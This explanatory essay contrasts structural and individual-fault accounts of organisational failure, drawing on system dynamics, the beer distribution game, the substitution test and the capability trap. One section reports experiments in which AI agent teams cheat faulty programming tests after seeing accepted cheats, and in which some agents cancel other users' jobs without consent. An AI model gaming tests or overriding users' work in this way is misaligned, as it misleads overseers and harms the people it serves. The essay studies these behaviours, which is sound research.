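# System Structure and Individual Blame in Managing the Risks of Advanced Technology

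## What it means to explain a failure by structure instead of fault

Airlines, hospitals and companies that build advanced AI all depend on many people, rules and machines working together. When such a system keeps failing, people commonly explain it in two ways. A structural explanation traces the failure to the lasting arrangement of roles, rules, incentives, information flows and physical links within which people act. It implies that most people in the same positions would have produced much the same result. An explanation by individual fault traces the failure to a person who fell short of what others could fairly expect of someone in that position. Both can be partly true of the same event, but they tend to lead to different remedies.

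Suppose the receptionist in a university department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take hers too, despite her repeated emails. One Monday, an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

The fault explanation is that the desk ran out of pens because Smith broke a rule he knew about. The structural explanation is that it ran out because everyone who walks past can reach the pens, the rule is enforced only by email, and only the receptionist suffers when the pens are gone. If Smith had been on leave, another professor would probably have taken the last of them before long.

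Someone who asks why the pens ran out may want to know what caused the shortage, what change would prevent the next one, or who deserves blame or owes repair. The answers differ. Smith's pen and the assistant's pen contributed equally to the shortage, along with every pen that went before them and the rate at which the receptionist restocks. The best prevention may be a locked drawer, which has nothing to do with either of them. Blame, in the sense of holding a person at fault with or without punishment, falls on Smith and not on the assistant. And the department may owe the receptionist a better supply of pens even if nobody who runs it did anything wrong. (Answerability gets much harder to settle when hundreds of people have each contributed a little.)

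People mix up these questions, and some experimental evidence shows how. The pen story comes from a 2008 study by Knobe and Fraser. In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers gave online participants a version in which Smith either had permission to take pens or didn't. On a seven-point scale, agreement that he "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 when the rules forbade taking pens and 3.70 when they allowed it. The rule barely affected agreement that he *took* a pen (5.82 against 5.97). Schwenkler and Sievers think people mostly use "X caused Y" to assign responsibility. The sample was small, and 55 of the 126 participants failed a comprehension check, but the effect on "caused" matches what Knobe and Fraser had found. An investigator who asks witnesses "who caused this?" should therefore expect them to name whoever broke a rule.

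Even the purely causal question has more than one good answer. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A because her final was the best. That her final was original and thoughtful doesn't fully explain her grade, because ten students could have written one like that and there would still have been only one A. The grading curve, rather than any fact about Mary, explains why only one was available.

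Haslanger also uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. In one example, Clyde stands up when the Queen walks in. Her entrance is the triggering cause and explains why he stood at that moment. The structuring cause is the etiquette that binds him as a subject, and it explains why he stood instead of clapping. The explanation by etiquette hardly depends on Clyde himself, since it would hold for anyone in his position. A later paper, *What is social structural explanation?* (2023), develops Haslanger's account by treating structure as a causal constraint.

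### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Donella Meadows's posthumous *Thinking in Systems* (2009) offers the most usable vocabulary for explaining how an arrangement of ordinary parts could produce a failure that nobody in it wants. Meadows defines a system as a set of things connected so that together they produce their own pattern of behaviour. A football team is a system by this definition, unlike sand on a road.

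A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath or pens on a desk. Flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own flows. A balancing loop counteracts change, as when a room gets cold and the thermostat switches on the furnace to warm it. A reinforcing loop amplifies change. For example, savings at 7 per cent interest double in about ten years because the interest earns interest. The receptionist's desk has a weak balancing loop, since she restocks when she runs out of pens, but the professors don't take pens more slowly when the stock is low.

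The trouble usually starts with delays. Meadows gives the example of a car dealer who wants enough cars on her lot to cover ten days of sales. Say she sells 20 cars a day, so she keeps 200. One morning demand rises by 10 per cent, to 22 a day, and stays there, so she now wants 220. The factory takes five days to deliver. Each morning she orders enough cars to replace a day's sales, plus a third of the gap she sees between the cars she has and the cars she wants.

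For five days, 20 cars arrive each day from the old orders while 22 leave. By the sixth morning the lot is down to 190 cars and the gap has grown from 20 cars to 30. But counting that morning's order, she has ordered 50 cars beyond replacement, because each day she saw mostly the same missing cars and ordered some of them again. When they all arrive she has too many, so she cuts her orders. The cuts also take five days to show, so she cuts too far, and the lot swings between too many cars and too few.

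She would make the problem worse by reacting faster, which is her natural response. If she had ordered half the gap each morning instead of a third, she would have had 75 extra cars on the way by day six, compared with 25 if she had ordered a sixth. In Meadows's own simulation, where the dealer also averages sales over five days before she trusts a trend, closing the gap faster likewise makes the swings much worse, and closing it more slowly damps out most of them. A regional manager who saw only the order book would conclude that this dealer was erratic, but replacing her with somebody more decisive would make the swings worse.

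### Where the approach came from

System dynamics, the modelling of how stocks, flows and feedback produce behaviour over time, began with a puzzle much like the dealer's. Jay Forrester had been a computer designer before he joined MIT's School of Management in 1956. Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*, describes him as impatient with operations research, which he thought pursued small efficiencies, while he wanted to know what makes companies succeed or fail. At General Electric's appliance plants in Kentucky, employment rose and fell on a three-year cycle, and the ordinary business cycle didn't seem enough to explain it. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, Forrester worked through the plants' stocks, flows and feedback by hand, including the managers' rules for hiring and layoffs, and showed that the instability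 came from inside the firm. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* as the field's founding work.

Meadows trained in that school and turned its lesson into the general claim that a system largely causes its own behaviour. She demonstrated this to students with a Slinky, a toy spring. She rested it on one palm, held it from above with her other hand, and pulled the palm away, and the spring bounced. Then she did the same with its box, which just hung there. Her hands had done the same thing both times, so the bouncing must have come from the spring. Her advice on leverage points, the places where a small change can alter the whole system, builds on this claim.

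That's right but incomplete, because a Slinky that stays on somebody's palm doesn't bounce either. The demonstration explains why the Slinky bounced when the box didn't. A student who said "because you took your hand away" was answering a different but valid question, about what triggered the bounce. Meadows overlooks the trigger in some of her illustrations. She writes that the flu virus doesn't attack people, who themselves set up the conditions for it to flourish, but someone who is never exposed to the virus never gets the flu. How large the "large extent" is matters a great deal, and it will vary from case to case.

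Accident researchers reached a similar view separately, by studying crashes and near-misses. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) notes that airlines around the world fly much the same aircraft and train their crews to very similar standards, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident differed between carriers by a factor of 42. A few careless pilots are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Reason attributes most of it to safety culture, but the figure alone can't establish this, because airlines also differ in their wealth and home countries, which he grants play a part. There are several rival theories of how organisations come to have accidents, but a test Reason recommends for telling structure from fault is more useful here.

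### The substitution test

Neil Johnston, an airline training captain, devised the test. One imagines replacing the person whose action contributed to the accident with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. One then asks whether the substitute would have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston thought, blame only hides what is wrong with the system and singles out one of its victims. James Reason suggests also asking the person's actual peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same.

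Reason contrasts this with a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning that some jobs demand so much skill, and put so much at stake, that a single lapse can justify dismissal. Reason objects that everyone makes errors, so by this standard every pilot would eventually have to be dismissed. Johnston's question has since spread well beyond aviation. A decision guide from EPUT, an NHS trust in England, requires managers investigating harm to a patient to consider whether the person's peers would have behaved the same way, whether the person missed training that their peers received, and whether senior staff failed to supervise. A yes to any of these counts against singling out the individual.

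The test is only a thought experiment, though, and without evidence about what other people do, an answer of "probably not" is a guess. The investigator already knows the outcome, and the peers may be protecting a colleague or flattering themselves. Meadows is confident that replacing one person in a position with another is unlikely to make much difference, but this is an empirical claim that needs evidence from cases where someone was actually replaced.

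An organization's structure also affects who fills its positions. Suppose a trading firm hires people with a taste for risk and promotes those who have the most of it. When one of them loses a fortune, his peers will say truthfully that they would have made the same bet, so he passes the test, though a random outsider might never have made it. The loss presumably comes from both the structure and the type of person it recruits, and the fix may well be to hire differently. But the test's result depends on whom one imagines as the substitute, and Johnston's wording makes a structural verdict more likely because it calls for someone from the same field. Reason's decision tree for grading unsafe acts has no branch for a peer group that shares a flaw. It covers the opposite case, in which a peer would have done better. If poor training or selection explains the difference, Reason classes the error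 as one the system induced.

Professor Smith passes the substitution test easily, since professors in his department typically do take the pens, but most people would still say he was in the wrong. What others would do is only a rough guide to what one may fairly expect of them. Reason deals with this earlier in the tree, by asking whether the person knowingly broke a clear, workable procedure. He accepts that a few people are reckless or malicious, and that a blanket amnesty would be unacceptable. So the substitution test is good evidence for or against a structural explanation, but only part of the case for or against blame.

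### The case for looking at people

The strongest opponents of structural explanation can accept all of its mechanics. They argue that people make structures and keep them going. Someone at General Electric wrote the hiring rules, other people went on applying them, and any of them could have stopped. On this view, "the structure did it" is an incomplete explanation, and because it names nobody, it is convenient for whoever had the most power over the arrangement. A philosophical version of this objection, methodological individualism, holds that any explanation of what people do must ultimately refer to what individuals believe and want. Haslanger quotes Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit on the worry behind it, which is that it is unclear how structural factors could affect people at all, other than by coming into their consciousness. Meadows herself concedes that replacing one leader with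 another, such as Brezhnev with Gorbachev, may turn a whole country in a new direction.

Haslanger's reply uses an imaginary couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally able, including at looking after a child. They can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn. Lisa freely quits her job for a good reason, to do what is best for her family. But Larry presumably wants that too, so her motive can't explain why she quit rather than him. The wage gap and the lack of affordable childcare can explain it, and they would push another woman in her position the same way, whatever her history or temperament. Haslanger agrees that Lisa, as an individual, could have done otherwise.

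This answers the philosophical worry better than it answers the complaint about power. Employers set the wages, not Lisa, so we can ask Johnston's question about them too: would another employer in that market have paid the same? If paying more would have ruined any employer who tried it, we have to look for the explanation at a higher level of the system; otherwise, it ends with a person who had a choice. Blame also depends on what people know. Before Forrester did his calculations, the managers at General Electric had little chance of seeing that their own hiring rules were causing the cycle, so it is hard to fault them. A manager who saw the calculations and kept the rules anyway would have been much more to blame.

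## Experiments that separate the structure from the people in it

In Johnston's test, an investigator imagines someone else in the same position. Researchers in a laboratory can actually make that substitution, putting many different people through one fixed arrangement to see whether the same failure recurs. They can also put the same worker into different arrangements. People remember their last attempt, so this is hard to do with them. AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools, with little human direction) make it easy, because every run can start from an identical copy.

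### The beer distribution game

MIT developed this game in the 1960s to teach management students about delays and feedback. Four players make up a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player takes in the beer that has arrived, ships what has been ordered from them, and owes whatever they can't ship. Each player's only decision is how much to order. The supplier takes two weeks to receive and fill an order, or longer if it has run out, and the beer spends two more weeks in transit. The factory brews its own beer, which takes three weeks.

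A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The four players all aim to keep their team's total cost down, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and 4 cases a week moving down the chain. In week 5 customers start buying 8 cases a week and continue until the end, which is the only change from outside.

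*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published 1989) drew on 48 games that students and company executives had played over four years. Eleven of the games, with 44 players, had good enough records to use. Those teams spent $2,028 on average. A simulated team with the same limited information and a well-tuned ordering rule spent $204.

All eleven games went wrong in much the same way. Stocks ran down, players ordered more and more, and then too much beer arrived. The swings in orders grew from retailer to factory, a pattern supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. Retailers' weekly orders peaked at 15 cases on average, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32, though customers never bought more than 8 a week. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so these figures if anything understate the effect.

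Sterman proposed that players order roughly as if they followed this rule:

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\ \hat{L}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,SL_t)\bigr)$$

- $O_t$ is the number of cases a player orders in week $t$. It can't be negative.
- $\hat{L}_t$ is the player's forecast of what the next player down will order. Each week the forecast moves a fraction $\theta$ of the way towards the latest order.
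- $S_t$ is the player's stock, minus any cases owed.
- $SL_t$ is the supply line, meaning cases that the player has ordered but not yet received.
- $S'$ is the player's target for stock plus whatever part of the supply line the player counts.
- $\alpha$ is the fraction of any shortfall that the player orders each week.
- $\beta$ is the fraction of the supply line that the player counts. At 1 the player counts all of it, and at 0 the player forgets every order until it arrives.

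Most of the trouble comes from $\beta$. Suppose a distributor has 12 cases in stock and orders half of any shortfall each week ($\alpha = 1/2$). For simplicity, she expects next week's orders to match this week's, and her own orders always arrive after three weeks. In week 5 the wholesaler starts ordering 8 cases instead of 4. Four cases arrive, eight leave, and her stock falls to 8.

If she ignores the supply line, her target is just the 12 cases she likes to keep. She orders 8 to cover sales plus 2 towards the 4 she is short, so 10 in all. In week 6 another 4 cases arrive and 8 leave. She is now 8 short, so she orders 12, though some of the beer she needs is already on its way. In week 7 she is 12 short and orders 14.

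If she counts the supply line, her target is 20: 12 in stock plus the 8 normally on the way when she orders. In week 5 she has 8 in stock and 8 on the way, so she is 4 short and orders 10, as before. But in week 6 she has 4 in stock and 14 on the way, so she is only 2 short and orders 9.

| Week | Stock, ignoring the supply line | Order | Stock, counting the supply line | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
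| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

By week 12 the forgetful distributor has 20 cases and is ordering 4 a week from the factory, while the wholesaler is still ordering 8 from her. The factory's manager sees only her orders, which rose from 4 to 14 and then fell back to 4. If he forgets his supply line too, he will amplify the swing. The careful distributor ends up with less stock than she started with because she never raised her target to suit the larger flow, but her orders give the factory's manager almost nothing to overreact to.

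When Sterman fitted the rule to each of the 44 players, it accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in their orders. Players counted an average of 34 per cent of their supply line ($\beta = 0.34$), and only five counted more than two-thirds.

The players themselves saw something quite different. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases to somewhere between 12 and 40 and then collapsed. They blamed their losses on fickle customers, few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings, and some refused to believe the real figures. (How managers explain trouble in their own organizations is a matter for the next section.)

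### How much depends on the player

Since every team oscillated, the swings can't come from a few odd individuals. But the simulated team faced the same delays and lack of communication, and its costs were a tenth as high. So the structure doesn't make failure inevitable. Under it, a mistake that most people make has severe consequences, which is enough for a structural explanation.

Some players do account for the supply line, as Sterman shows by comparing two factory managers. The Grizzly manager ignored it entirely ($\beta = 0$) and ordered about two-thirds of any shortfall each week. Orders from the Grizzly distributor rose from 4 to 20, and the factory's own rose from 4 to 50. The Suds manager faced a harsher shock, with the distributor's orders reaching 50. But he counted the whole supply line and corrected only about a third of any shortfall each week, and the factory's orders rose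 by less than the distributor's. The Grizzly team's orders would presumably have been much steadier with the Suds manager running its factory. Meadows's claim that replacing one person makes little difference therefore holds for a typical replacement but not for a good one.

Players in the original game don't know what customers will order, but the swings persist when this uncertainty is reduced or removed, which suggests that bad reasoning contributes to them. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players how likely each level of demand was, and the effect remained. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, fixed demand at 4 cases a week for the whole game, told everyone so, showed it on every screen, and started each team in perfect balance. Everyone could have won by ordering 4 cases every week. None of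 the ten teams stayed close to that, and one factory ordered 500 cases in a single week.

Some of those players had worked out the right answer but didn't trust their teammates to do the same. They ordered a little extra as protection, but every player in this version started with no stock, so the extra orders put their suppliers behind and caused the swings the players feared. The researchers therefore announced the best ordering rule to everybody, and the typical spread of orders (the median standard deviation) fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4. In another version, each human played with three programmed players that always followed the rule, and the humans' orders varied less than half as much as those of retailers in the basic game.

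Yet the median $\beta$ was 0.08 in the basic game, 0.10 after the announcement and 0.14 with programmed partners. Most people still largely ignored their outstanding orders after hearing the instruction to count them. The improvement probably came from steadier expectations about other players and less sharp reactions to shortfalls.

Better information has a similarly limited effect. In a 2003 experiment, Croson and Donohue shared the retailer's sales data with the whole chain, which steadied the orders of players further up but reduced only that part of the bullwhip effect. Their 2006 paper reported that letting players see one another's stocks reduced the swings without ending them. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, repeated that comparison with much larger samples and confirmed it only in part. Orders swung less at both universities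 when players could see the stocks, but the difference at the main site in Texas could easily have been chance (p = 0.22), and the one in Wisconsin was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Some players at both sites also ordered far more erratically than anyone in the original study.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents and found that the choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied. Many older models incurred about ten times the costs of human teams. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. The best set-up, which also gave the agents shared data, better instructions and limits on their orders, had costs up to 80 per cent lower than those of student teams.

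Even so, when the researchers replayed the game with the same customer demand, the agents' decisions differed from run to run, and the differences grew from the retailer up to the factory. A better player introduces less error, but the chain still magnifies the rest.

### The same AI agent, alone and in a team

Three studies from autumn 2026 hold the agent fixed and change the arrangement. In one task from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and each treatment costs $4,000. Catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 of the 28, which brings the average to $1,080 per patient. The agents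 have to choose how many missed cases, each of them fatal, to accept to save money.

In one set-up, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder, with the same AI model in all nine roles. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The drop was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models.

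Srinivasan and colleagues explain this by diffusion of responsibility, an idea from 1960s research on bystanders. Each member of a group does less about a problem than they would alone, because it seems to be somebody else's job. Agents in the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick people. When they did discover this, they tried to fix it less often. Statistically, these three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap between one agent and a team.

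That percentage is weaker evidence than the gap in results. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangement caused the gap. But they didn't assign agents to test or not to test, and whatever makes some teams test more might also make them write better programs. The AI model that scored the transcripts also received each run's result before reading them, though it had to support every mark with a quotation.

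The experiment also tested remedies. When the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, the catch rate rose by an average of 26 points across the five models, enough to close the gap. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. If people behave the same way, which this experiment can't show, an employer who responds to an accident by reminding all staff that safety is everyone's job may achieve very little.

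But diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain everything, even with the same agents in the same laboratory. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse, by about 12 points. Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for only 16 per cent of that gap, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding a safety lead alone barely reduced the gap, but a lead with a written specification recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

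In those tasks all the agents worked for one client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared each team with a single agent that served all the users. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and the budget is too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value and the team achieved 30 per cent, although its members could message each other. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

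As teams grew from 4 members to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. This looks like diffusion of responsibility again, and much the same remedy worked. With an extra agent told to rank the jobs by value, the Claude teams outperformed the single agent, except in the largest groups.

In a different setting, where agents jointly order food or book a trip, having a lead made almost no difference. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 teams that had failed to honour one user's request. When only a lead could check out, 47 per cent of the teams succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without changes. The teams had failed because agents paid before reading their messages. With a software check that blocked payment until agents had read them, 73 per cent succeeded.

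In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5 per cent of cases. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised this to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent achieved without them. So work divided among several agents can still be done well. Comparing a team with a single agent also changes two things at once, because the single agent has everybody's information and makes the decision alone.

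The way a system is arranged can also spread bad conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to cheat the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

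Vaid traced some of this to very small features of the set-up. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when they had nobody to copy, because a sentence in their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't read it.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly deterred other agents. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions carried no labels, such warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when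 the honest agents stayed silent.

Some agents still resisted. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the shared-budget experiment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the model explains 5 per cent of the variation in safety scores, and the arrangement explains another 16 per cent. In their recommender task, the model explains 24 per cent and the arrangement only 6 per cent. These shares would have been different if the researchers had tested five nearly identical models or more extreme arrangements, so they don't measure how much structure matters in general.

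### From a laboratory result to an actual accident

The beer game shows that ordinary people who share a goal can reliably produce an expensive failure that none of them wants, and then blame it on someone outside. The experiments with AI agents show that changing only the arrangement can make the same agent behave much worse. An investigator should therefore take a structural explanation seriously even when every individual had a clean record. But these findings are about how often something happens, so they can't by themselves establish what caused a particular accident.

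In Vaid's figures for the model gpt-5.6-terra, 17 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 58 per cent did when it showed one. So out of every 58 agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, about 17 would have cheated anyway and about 41 wouldn't have. We can't tell from these figures which group a particular agent belongs to. Investigators of a real accident know even less, because they have no equivalent of the 17 per cent figure. They can't rerun the week with the warning removed or with a different shift on duty.

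They also need evidence that the laboratory mechanism operated in the case before them. Sterman makes this point about the beer game, writing that it isn't credible that individual managers forget the goods they have on order. He suggests instead that in real markets each firm knows its own orders but not its rivals', so they all respond to the same shortage and together overshoot. That would produce similar swings for a different reason, and teaching each manager to count the goods on order would not prevent them. Croson and colleagues note that field data show the bullwhip effect more in some industries than in others.

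Someone who suspects diffusion of responsibility after an accident should check the emails, logs and interviews to see whether several people saw the problem, whether each of them thought it belonged to another team, and whether any of them could have stopped the work. If only one person saw the problem, and that person had the authority to act but did nothing, experiments on teams are no excuse, however large their effects.

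## How people come to be blamed for what the structure did

The players in the beer game blamed customers they never met, but managers in a real company can blame their own staff. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how a manager can wrongly conclude that the staff are lazy, act on that belief, and get results that seem to confirm it.

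### The capability trap

The model in *Getting Quality the Old-Fashioned Way* (Repenning and Sterman, 1997) distinguishes defects from whatever keeps producing them. In one example, products kept coming out of a paint shop with small scratches. Repainting fixed one product at a time. The scratches came from workers' watches, jewellery and belt buckles, and the plant prevented them by giving workers gloves and aprons.

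In the model, defects are one stock and the causes of defects ("process problems") are another. The bookkeeping is simple:

$$N = G - d_{in} + d_{out}, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = d_{in} - d_{out}$$

Here $N$ is usable output, $G$ is everything the plant makes, $d_{in}$ is the rate of new defects, $d_{out}$ is the rate of repairs, and $D$ is the number of defects waiting for repair. More process problems create new defects faster. Process problems build up as machines wear and products change, and they go away only when somebody has time to find and remove them.

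The rest of the 2002 model is a diagram of causes, without equations. A simpler version is easier to run with numbers. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, treat output as hours worked times capability, meaning usable units per hour. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers*, add a rule for how capability changes. In monthly steps, the two together are:

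$$P_t = C_t W_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t + aI_t - \delta C_t$$

- $P_t$ is output in month $t$, $C_t$ is capability and $W_t$ is hours spent producing.
- $I_t$ is hours spent on maintenance, training and improvement.
- $a$ is how much capability each of those hours adds, and $\delta$ is the share of capability that wears away each month.

In an imaginary plant, each worker has a 42-hour week: 30 hours producing, 10 on maintenance and training, and 2 idle. Capability is 10 units an hour, so each worker makes 300 units a week. Capability falls by 5 per cent a month, or 0.5 units an hour. Each weekly hour of maintenance and training restores 0.05 units an hour each month, so the 10 hours exactly offset the loss.

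Now the manager demands 360 units. That takes 36 hours, so the workers give up their 2 idle hours and take the other 4 from maintenance. From then on, they take as many hours from maintenance as they need to hit the target.

| Month | Capability | Hours producing | Hours on maintenance | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 300 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 360 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 36.7 | 5.3 | 360 |
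| 3 | 9.6 | 37.6 | 4.4 | 360 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 38.6 | 3.4 | 360 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 39.9 | 2.1 | 360 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 41.5 | 0.5 | 360 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 42.0 | 0 | 347 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 42.0 | 0 | 330 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 42.0 | 0 | 313 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 42.0 | 0 | 297 |

For six months the manager sees output exactly on target. In month 7 it slips, and the obvious explanation is that the workers have started slacking again. By month 10 they are working every available hour and producing less than they did before the pressure began.

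The plant is in serious trouble well before it shows in the output. If the manager went back to the old target of 300 at the start of month 4, the workers would need 32.2 hours to meet it, leaving 9.8 hours for maintenance, which is enough to rebuild capability. At the start of month 5, they would need 33.3 hours, and the remaining 8.7 would be slightly too little to offset the wear, so capability would keep falling even under the old target.

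A healthier plant could withstand the same pressure. If capability had started at 13 units an hour, 360 units would take only 27.7 hours, and the remaining 14.3 hours would be enough to improve capability further. Rahmandad and colleagues find this kind of tipping point in their model and use it to explain why so many firms cut long-term investment to meet quarterly targets, yet so few collapse. A manager who correctly learns at a healthy plant that pressure works can therefore ruin a weaker plant by applying the same pressure there.

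### Why the belief confirms itself

In month 1, output rises by six hours' worth of work. Two of those hours come from idle time and four from skipped improvement work, the same figures Repenning and Sterman use in their own example. A manager who can't see the skipped work attributes all six hours to harder work, and so overestimates how much the pressure increased effort by a factor of three. The workers are unlikely to correct the manager, because they would have to admit skipping the improvement work.

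The right decision would also look like a mistake at first. If the manager of the imaginary plant moved the workers to 27 hours of production and 15 of maintenance, output would drop at once to 270, return to 300 in month 6, and reach 360 only in month 23. Few managers with quarterly targets could wait that long.

Managers who distrust their staff tend to watch them more closely, and this can lead to the behavior they feared. An employee who has to meet incompatible targets will eventually fudge one of them. When the manager finds out, the fudging looks like proof that the staff needed watching.

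Repenning and Sterman found people being blamed for what the structure did in the electronics division of a large American carmaker, drawing on 64 interviews with 56 people. Senior managers there checked the output of single machines, and supervisors had to keep every worker busy. So a supervisor whose line could make 800 units a day would build up a private stock of parts and make all 800, even when the schedule called for 700. The extra stock slowed the plant down, and the managers responded with closer scrutiny. Engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule.

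The same executive led two attempts at reform. The first, in the factories, cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one, and freed so much floor space that the division could drop two of five planned plants. The second was meant to speed up product development. Engineers were to freeze customers' requirements early, document reusable designs and pass formal reviews, on top of their existing work. None of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their job, and they said they had no time for it. Managers said the engineers lacked discipline, and the manager in charge speculated that Western engineers were culturally less disciplined than Japanese or German ones.

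Repenning and Sterman think delays explain the difference. A factory change produced results within months, while a development project took more than three years, so the engineers never got the early gains that would have freed up time for more improvement. Both cases had the same leader, which counts against leadership as the explanation. But the study covered only two cases, chosen because one had gone very well and the other badly, and it relied on people recalling events whose outcome they knew. Factories and design offices also differ in ways other than their delays.

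Better evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont, where a team simulated the maintenance version of the trap and turned the simulation into a game for staff. At plants that adopted the programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7 per cent. Du Pont didn't assign plants to the programme at random, so keener managers may explain some of the gap. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the game too. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do it for eight years, so a lack of engineering knowledge hadn't been what stopped them.

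It is unclear how common the capability trap is. In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software organisations and argue that well-meaning managers who adjust workload in small steps to find the best level will systematically overshoot it. *The Capability Trap* looks for the same pattern in foster care, prisons and healthcare, but most of the evidence comes from manufacturing and petrochemicals, so the paper presents the trap's spread beyond those industries only as a hypothesis.

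### How strong is the bias towards blaming people?

Repenning and Sterman also appeal to the psychological claim that people explain conduct by a person's character when the situation explains it better. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz demonstrated it in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (1977) by randomly assigning students to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. The questioners wrote hard questions from their own knowledge, so almost anyone would have looked clever in that role. Observers still rated the questioners' general knowledge at 82 out of 100 and the contestants' at 49. The contestants also rated the questioners as more knowledgeable.

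There is little support for a related claim, which was in textbooks for decades, that people excuse their own conduct by pointing to the situation but explain other people's by character. In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), Malle combined 173 studies and found an average difference between zero and a tenth of a standard deviation, depending on the measure. The quiz result could still hold, because Malle compared how people explain themselves with how they explain others, and everybody could overrate character in both cases.

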